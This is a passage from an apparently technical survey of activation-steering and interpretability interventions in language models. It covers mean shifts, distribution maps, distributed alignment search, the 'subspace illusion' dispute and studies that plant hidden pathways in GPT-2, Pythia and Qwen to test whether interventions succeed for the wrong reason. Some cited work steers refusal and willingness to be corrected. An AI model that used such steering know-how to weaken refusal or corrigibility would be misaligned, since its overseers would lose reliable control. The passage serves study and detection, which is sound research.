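| Works | Works | The difference in means is enough, and there is no evidence that anything else matters |
| Fails | Works | Some property other than the mean matters, provided that equally large control maps fail |
| Works | Fails | Matching more of the target class does not help, or the richer map is badly estimated |
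| Fails | Fails | Neither change is enough at this layer and position, or the effects of several changes cancel |

Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity results for Llama3-8B are an example of the first row, since matching the spread of each coordinate added almost nothing to matching its mean. Singh and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large are closer to the second row, but they lack the equally large control map that row requires.

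The third row is surprising because the richer map also matches the mean. Dalili and colleagues found a similar result in Llama3.1-8B, where the difference of means improved truthfulness more than the full affine map did. Noise in the covariance estimate could explain this, or the mean shift may work because it moves activations to a region where activations from the target class are rare.

When both interventions fail, the researcher can replace the whole activation with one from a real target text. If that fails too, changing this layer and position is not enough. If it succeeds, the maps missed something the behaviour depends on. Che and Li made a comparison of this kind with questions that called something either by its common name or by a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game Battlefield Play4Free. Gemma answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the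 common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the relevant information was present at that position. Copying only the value of a feature that supposedly marks known subjects lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so that feature did not carry the information.

### Why success with a richer map is less specific

Replacing the whole activation often changes the behaviour, but this shows only that information relevant to the behaviour passes through that layer and position, not which part of the activation matters. Richer maps have a milder version of this problem. A covariance has far more entries than a mean, and an improvement from matching it could come from any of them.

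If a mean shift does not change the behaviour, many other differences between the classes could still drive it. If a map brings new source activations close to the full target distribution and the behaviour still does not change, that is evidence against all of those differences at once, at least at that layer and position.

When a mapping succeeds, a researcher can narrow down which property was responsible by matching one more property at a time and checking where the behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues did this within a fixed subspace. A complementary test matches everything except the suspected property. For example, if toxicity seems to depend on correlations, the researcher can match the mean and spread of each coordinate but keep the source correlations. If toxicity falls just as much, matching the correlations was not needed to reduce it.

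### Why the same change can fail in some texts

A concept direction can have a strong effect in one text and none in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small intervention into three factors. If the researcher adds a vector v to an activation, the total probability of the words that express the concept changes by approximately

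σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv).

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and Jv lists how much v changes each token's score. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. σₚ and Corrₚ are the standard deviation and correlation over all tokens, weighted by their probability. The three factors have the following meanings:

- *Capacity*, σₚ(Jv), measures how strongly the output responds to v at all.
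- *Responsiveness*, σₚ(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context.
- *Alignment*, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether v raises the scores of the concept's tokens in particular.

If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, the responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1%. If the other two factors are equal, the same vector therefore has about five times as much effect when q is 50% as when it is 1%.

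Shafran and Geva added difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts to the activations of four models, using 16,000 contexts from ordinary web text. For each factor (capacity, responsiveness and alignment), they compared cases in the top quarter with cases in the bottom quarter. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding a concept's vector could suppress that concept.

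The effect of adding a vector also depends on which token it is added to. In one example, the prompt was "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researchers added a vector for "green". The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". By the formula, adding the vector at "green" would raise the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last token.

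A failed intervention is weak evidence against a concept region if the prompts leave the concept almost no chance of appearing. For example, mapping activations into the toxic region may not change how a model fills in a tax form, even if the model uses that region in an argument. A better test uses prompts where both toxic and harmless continuations are plausible.

The formula describes only small changes, while a map between classes may move activations a long way. The output can also be sensitive to a direction along which natural activations hardly vary, so high capacity isn't evidence that the model uses that direction.

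### Control maps

The usual control for a mean shift is a random vector of the same length. For the full affine map, a researcher can keep the amounts by which W stretches and shrinks activations but choose the axes at random, then rescale the displacements so their average size matches the original map's.

A random vector of the same length is a lenient control, however. Shafran and Geva found that most directions have little effect on the output. In each model, the sensitivity was equivalent to that of only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total. The differences of means had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length. A random vector may therefore fail to change the behaviour because the later layers barely respond to it. A fairer control changes the next-token probabilities by the same overall amount. The difference of means for an unrelated concept, scaled to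 have that effect, would be a good choice.

To test the fitting procedure, the researcher shuffles the class labels at random and fits the map again. W should be close to the identity matrix, apart from sampling noise. The difference between the class means should be close to zero, so it must be scaled up before it can serve as a control of equal size.

A third class makes the prediction more specific. With two classes, a map may seem to work just because the activations have left the source region. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, used six colours instead. If a and b are unit vectors for the original and new colours, the intervention is

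T(h) = h − ⟨h, a⟩a + ⟨h, a⟩b.

The intervention takes an activation's component along vector a and moves it to vector b. In one image, this made a model describe a red rose as blue. If the intervention had only removed the original colour, the model could have named any of several others. In tests on 60 photographs, vectors from class averages worked better than vectors from trained probes. This is a single-direction intervention, but a researcher can test a class-to-class map the same way, by fitting maps from one class to several others and checking that each produces its own target.

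The test texts should be new, and preferably from a different source than the training texts, so that a map can't succeed just because it fits quirks of one collection. The researcher should also compare maps at strengths that harm ordinary text equally. Otherwise, a map that makes text much less fluent than another may remove more toxicity only because it damages the text more.

### Steering, swapping and erasing correctness

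Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied three kinds of causal test to the same concept, whether an answer is correct. The two classes were a language model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. Only one of the tests changed the model's output.

In that test, they fitted a direction that separated the two classes on 200 questions and added it while the models answered 617 other questions. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between strengths −5 and +5. A negative number means the error rate rose.

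| Model | Fitted direction | Random direction | Random, perpendicular to fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The fitted direction helped in every model, and the result for Qwen2-7B is far beyond chance. The controls are less convincing than they look, because the two are almost the same vector. Cho and colleagues made the perpendicular control by removing the random vector's component along the fitted direction, which is tiny in thousands of dimensions. Each model therefore has little more than one random control. In Gemma, that control changed the error rate slightly more than the fitted direction did, but with the opposite sign.

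The effect is also much smaller than we would expect if steering had moved the activations fully into a "correct" region. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering and 52% at strength +5. The researchers scored answers by their word overlap with reference answers, a rough measure of correctness. They also did not check whether the steered activations resembled those on correct answers.

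In the second test, Cho and colleagues swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers. They trained a rotation to select a few directions in which a swap would reverse a classifier's output. The best number of directions was between one and five in all five models tested, so they conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. But they swapped parts of stored activations and scored the results with the classifier, without running the language model on them. The five-dimension limit therefore applies to the classifier, and the language model may use more.

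The erasure test has the same limitation. Before erasure, a detector ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. After erasure, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. The erased direction is therefore necessary for detecting correctness with a linear classifier. Testing whether the model's answers depend on it would require erasing it while the model answers questions and checking whether the answers get worse.

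*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also scores its sufficiency and necessity tests with a probe, so it makes no claim about which tokens the model predicts.

In Qwen2-7B, a classifier that used only the distances to the two class means scored 0.913, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Allowing each class its own covariance raised the score to 0.921, and dividing each class into two or three clusters lowered it. For the purpose of classification, then, the classes differ mostly in their means. But in both imaginary models above, the effect of matching the covariance depended on what the later layers computed, which classifiers of this kind don't measure.

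The region may also be specific to these questions. Detectors trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. For a fourth dataset, the direction that best detected correctness was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA.

### When a vector detects a concept but suppresses it

A map can bring activations into a concept's region and still have the opposite effect on behaviour. Torop, Masoomi and Dy found such cases in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module (*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, 2026). They studied five concepts, including refusal and wealth-seeking, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean activations on texts with and without the concept.

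Many of these vectors detected the concept very well, but adding them made the model express it less. One vector in Qwen ranked texts with wealth-seeking above texts without it 97% of the time, yet adding it steadily lowered the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it raised that preference. The researchers chose three such vectors for each model and concept, 45 in total, and confirmed the pattern on new questions. Tan and colleagues had found this reversal on individual inputs, but here the average effect was reversed too.

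Reversed effects were common among heads that detected a concept well. Across the five concepts in Gemma, 52 of the 529 vectors from these heads had a strong effect in the expected direction, and 42 had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Of the 91 vectors for whole-layer outputs, 9 had a strong effect in the expected direction and none had one in the opposite direction. Maps that act on a whole layer's activation therefore seem much less likely to have a reversed effect than maps for single heads.

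To find the reversed heads without generating text, Torop and colleagues added each vector and checked whether activations in later heads moved toward or away from their own "concept present" side. The sign of the average movement distinguished reversed vectors from ordinary ones in 82% of cases. This test does not explain the reversal, but researchers can use it to choose each vector's sign before measuring behaviour.

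They then applied this to a standard method that steers many heads at once. For refusal in Gemma, a language model rated the answers from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.45 without steering and 2.48 with it. Leaving out the heads identified as reversed raised the score to 2.73, and reversing the vectors in those heads raised it to 3.18. The method had seemed to do nothing because the effects of different heads worked against each other. Across all three models and five concepts, choosing the sign this way improved 27 of 30 results for promoting or suppressing a concept.

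The same thing happened with a distribution map. Torop and colleagues used activation transport (AcT), the coordinate-wise method described earlier, with one map to promote each concept and another to suppress it. They swapped the two maps in the heads already identified as reversed. The table shows the average ratings on the same scale.

| Model and concept | No intervention | Promote: AcT | Promote: AcT with exchange | Suppress: AcT | Suppress: AcT with exchange |
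|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal | 2.45 | 2.46 | 3.01 | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| Qwen, short-sightedness | 1.76 | 1.83 | 2.54 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Olmo, willingness to be corrected | 1.56 | 2.49 | 2.73 | 1.56 | 1.19 |

The exchange helped in all six comparisons, although the researchers had identified the reversed heads using ordinary steering vectors. For refusal in Gemma, neither the difference of means nor the distribution map appeared to work at first. The heads had a considerable effect on refusal, but a researcher who saw only those first results might have concluded that refusal doesn't depend on them. The six comparisons cover only three of the fifteen combinations of model and concept, and the researchers tuned the number of heads and the strength separately for each version.

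In a reversed head, the activations can land where those of the concept class lie while the model expresses the concept less, so premise 1 can hold while premise 2 fails. The reason is unknown. Later layers might correct for a strong signal from such a head. Or many heads may change together on real texts with the concept, so that changing only some of them creates a combination the model rarely encounters.

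## When an intervention leaves the natural distribution

A map can pass all the tests described so far and still produce the expected output through a computation that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. This is a *wrong-mechanism success*. It can happen when an intervention creates an activation outside the *natural distribution*, which consists of the activations that the model produces when nobody intervenes. Training shapes the later layers to handle natural activations, and their response to other activations is largely accidental. An activation from outside the distribution may switch on neurons that are normally silent, and these may happen to push the output in the expected direction.

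### How easily activations leave

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a geometric case. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, with one activation at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc. This is the largest distance possible, because each activation contributes at most r² to the squared distance.

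They also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between points in a region always gives another point in the region only if the region contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it, since repeated swaps can build any such combination. If such a region is also convex, with no dents or holes, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Activations whose coordinates are correlated do not fill such a box.

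The proof shows that some swaps leave the region, but not how many, so Grant and colleagues measured the divergence caused by three common interventions in language models. The first added a difference of means, in a task where the model has to track which attribute belongs to which entity. The second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third swapped a learned part of the activation between prompts. The researchers used optimal transport only to measure divergence, with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that activations must travel to turn one distribution into another. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

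The third intervention uses *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. It takes two prompts that differ in that variable, a recipient with activation h and a donor with activation h′. With a single direction v of length one, the swap is

T(h) = h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v.

The intervention replaces the recipient activation's component along v with the donor's and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts v until the model answers as if the variable had changed. The inserted value is always natural, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be. Training also rewards only the right answer, regardless of how the model produces it.

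### When divergence matters

Some divergence has no effect. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v doesn't change what that layer computes. Or suppose the later layers use only the sign of one coordinate. Replacing its value with another of the same sign may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but only relative to a particular claim. A change that doesn't affect the output may still alter a component in between, which matters to someone studying that component.

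They also built a small network in which a mean shift succeeds for the wrong reason. It has three units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

- Unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two activations, and the difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

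| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the mean shift, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the mean shift, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Mean of A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

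The mean shift changes the answer to "A" for both B activations, so it succeeds both times if judged by output alone. But for the first, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. For the second, it comes from unit 1, which also activates for a natural A activation.

Grant and colleagues then move the first shifted activation to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations. Unit 3 turns off and the answer returns to "B". That mixture is the mean of class A, so the network classifies the mean of class A as "B". An optimal-transport map would avoid the problem here by sending each B activation to one of the two A activations, where the network answers "A" and unit 3 stays off.

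Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number that represents context. On natural activations, the answer is "C" only if this number exceeds 1.25. When the mean shift switches on unit 3, the threshold drops to 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time and miss the side effect.

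### Training swaps to stay closer

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and average them to get a vector c. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the extra term is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c),

where cos is the cosine similarity. This pulls ĥ toward c in both position and direction.

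In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this kind of term alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, with about the same accuracy (99.9% versus 99.7%).

The new term also helped swaps carry over to new classes. In a separate experiment on the artificial data, Grant and colleagues fitted swaps on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 fits, swaps that produced activations farther from natural ones tended to be less accurate on the new group, and this distance statistically explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Only some of the fits used the new term, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the training methods.

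Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay off. Another weakness is that c is an average of natural activations, which may not be natural itself. In the small network above, pulling activations toward the mean of class A would produce the answer "B".

### The dispute over subspace illusions

The concern about hidden pathways goes back to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which describes a network with three hidden units. For an input x, their activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output.

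Now let v be the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and suppose we swap along it from a donor with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, matching the donor's, even though the third unit is unchanged. The two runs differ along v only because of the first unit, which the output ignores. The swap changes the output through the second unit, which is normally dormant.

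Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people, say Mary and John, then names John again as he hands something over, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to make the model answer "John", once inside that MLP and once on the whole layer's activation. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

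| What they swapped | Reduction in gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations inside the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the layer's activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The layer's whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

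Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Copying all of the MLP's internal activations had no such effect, because this inserts a natural state, in which the dormant part stays dormant. The direction in the layer's activation passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

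In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an ignored part. They apply Makelov and colleagues' check to the third unit of the small network, which both sides accept as the genuine carrier. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

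That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to one before swapping. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would increase the loss, but it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check. Because the network has a single output, removing the ignored part leaves the same direction whatever the starting point, so this network can't show whether the check is reliable. Inside GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions remain, so the check can distinguish between directions.

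Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about the flipped answers. Few researchers would claim to have found a mechanism from a swap that flips 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so one that closes half the gap is still important. They also report that many swaps meant to change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, do flip the answer. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, any direction that forces one particular answer would pass.

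The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swaps in the layer's activation flipped about 70% of answers, while swaps inside the MLP flipped 4%. The groups disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the mechanism if its effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Their argument about GPT-2 depends partly on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units.

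Class-to-class maps are less prone to this problem. A dormant unit has the same value in both classes, so the difference of means has no component along it, and a mean shift does not change it. A map that reproduces the target class's covariance cannot make the unit vary either, since the unit does not vary in that class. But neither argument applies to neurons in later layers that respond to unusual combinations, like unit 3 in Grant and colleagues' network.

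### Planting hidden pathways

To settle such disputes in a real language model, researchers need cases where they know which interventions worked for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created such cases by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had two tasks, which were to choose the verb after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" and to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, layer and type of pathway.

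A planted unit sits in an MLP after the layer where the researcher intervenes. It computes

ReLU(⟨u, x⟩ − b),

where x is the input to that MLP, u is a chosen direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of ⟨u, x⟩ on any prompt in the benchmark. If that largest value is 4 and b is 4.2, the unit gives exactly zero on every prompt. An intervention that raises the value to 5 makes it give 0.8. Each configuration with a hidden pathway has 24 such units, and they use four ways of connecting them to the output:

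- *Silent*: new units that affect the scores of possible next words directly.
- *Hijack*: units that drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed*: units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: units that drive 128 existing neurons, none of which may leave its natural range. Only the combination of their values is unusual.

Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it again with the planted units switched off. An intervention that gave the expected answer the first time is a wrong-mechanism success if the answer flips in the second run. They also call an intervention "pathway-dominated" if the planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

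The interventions included copying the whole activation, adding the difference of means at strengths up to 5, and several versions of DAS. They did not include a map that matches covariances or transports one distribution to another, and Grant and colleagues did not test one either, so any conclusions about such maps from these studies are inferences.

### Why distance is a poor guide

An obvious check is to measure how far an altered activation lies from natural ones at the layer of the intervention. Liu and Chen tested whether this distance separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for guessing.

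On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. On the verb task, the two measures scored between 0.20 and 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The comparison also includes only successes. When they scored all interventions, including failures, the same distances predicted whether a pathway dominated the decision better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.84. Large moves tend to activate hidden pathways, but among interventions that gave the expected answer, a short distance was not evidence that the success was genuine.

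### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen instead examine what happens after the intervention. They record the range of values each later MLP neuron takes at the last token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range. If much of the margin between the two answers disappears, the decision depended on unusual activity. The test can be run without knowing where the pathways are.

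The table gives the AUROC on the pronoun task. The column for visible pathways covers the silent, hijack and distributed types, in which single neurons leave their range. For the last column, the researchers first moved the later activity toward nearby natural activity, which can correct unusual combinations of values as well as unusual single values.

| Model | Nearest natural activation, all types | Downstream test, visible pathways | Downstream test, in-range | Downstream test with correction, in-range |
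|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On the verb task, the downstream test scored 0.88 to 1.00 for visible pathways. For in-range pathways, it scored 0.94 in GPT-2 but only 0.63 to 0.65 in the larger models. The correction raised the larger models' scores to between 0.75 and 0.85.

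Silent units are almost guaranteed to score high because their natural range is zero. Forcing them into that range switches them off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the label. The in-range results are the more realistic trial, and the test is unreliable there.

### Optimisation finds the shortcut

DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task were pathway-dominated. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Nothing in the training favours the model's own mechanism over a shortcut that gives the same answer more easily.

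In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely solved this problem. On the pronoun task with visible planted pathways, the share of successes that depended mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

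Researchers fit mean shifts and most distribution maps without using the model's output, so the fitting cannot select for a shortcut in this way. This advantage is smaller if they choose the layer, strength or number of clusters by the effect on the output, because that also selects for whatever produces the desired output.

### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often unmodified models have such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the downstream test on the unmodified models too, and added a third task, completing sentences with names. They counted a success as suspicious if forcing neurons into their natural ranges removed more than a typical natural margin.

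For whole-activation copies, the difference of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. For the difference of means, the figure was at most 0.2%, even though many of those interventions moved the activations well past the target mean. This is reassuring for mean shifts, but in models with planted pathways, the same criterion flagged at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes for in-range pathways, compared with 80% to 94% for visible ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position.

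The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers excluded both the direction that DAS normally finds and the main direction of natural variation. DAS still found interventions that worked, but 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All of these occurred at the last token and depended on neurons that are also active on ordinary prompts, but the intervention drove those neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses, and later layers may compensate when the test restricts a neuron.

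Excluding directions does not always lead to suspicious successes. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples after the researchers excluded its usual direction and one main direction of variation, and none of those 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the directions they excluded.

### What matching the target distribution can rule out

If the altered activation and everything else the later layers use occur together on ordinary inputs, the later computation does too. Distribution matching comes closer to meeting this condition than a mean shift does, as in the small network with the silent third unit, because it removes one source of error, an activation that is unnatural by itself. But matching the target distribution at one layer and position does not ensure that the altered activation occurs on ordinary inputs together with everything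 else the later layers use.

An intervention can leave the natural distribution even if each activation it produces is natural on its own, because later layers also use the activations at other tokens. Suppose a map moves the last activation of a toxic sentence exactly onto an activation from a harmless one. The earlier tokens' activations remain toxic, and later layers still use them through attention. This combination may never occur in ordinary text. Applying the map at every position does not necessarily help, because each activation may land on one from a different harmless text, and together they may correspond to no text.

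Another reason is that real maps match the target only approximately. Coordinate-wise maps, for example, ignore correlations between coordinates. Matching each coordinate separately is not enough, because in the in-range pathways every neuron had a natural value and the combination still changed the answer. LinEAS, which fits maps at all layers together, brings later layers closer to their natural values, but it also compares them one coordinate at a time.

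Small errors can also matter. Liu and Chen placed their thresholds between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations above the largest natural value, so a slight overshoot in the right direction was enough to activate a unit. Steering at partial strength raises a similar problem, which Wurgaft and colleagues found on straight paths between weekdays.

To adapt the downstream test to a class-to-class map, such as one from toxic to harmless text, a researcher would record the later neurons' ranges on real harmless texts, apply the map to toxic texts, and force the neurons into those ranges. If toxicity returns, the map's effect depended on activity that harmless text does not produce. If toxicity stays low, the effect does not depend on individual neurons leaving their ranges, but it could still depend on unusual combinations of values. Open-ended text has no fixed pair of answers, so the researcher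 would also need a substitute for the margin, such as the difference in score between an insulting next word and a neutral one.

Researchers can get stronger evidence when they know what the model should compute next. In the task where a model keeps a written record of its state, Shih and colleagues replaced the activation for one state with an activation from another sequence, in which a different move came next. In one version of the task, the model applied the current move to the new state in 80% of cases and repeated the other sequence's result in 20%. Blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect in that version, but in a second version no single component accounted for more than 24%.

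On the same task, an ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, against 80% for the targeted edit. It changed the activation 2.2 times as much as the edit did, and at most 13% of the change's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state. Later layers might still have converted this change into the right state, so the comparison does not prove that the vector used a different mechanism. Such tests are hard to apply to toxicity because no fixed rule determines what the model should compute next.
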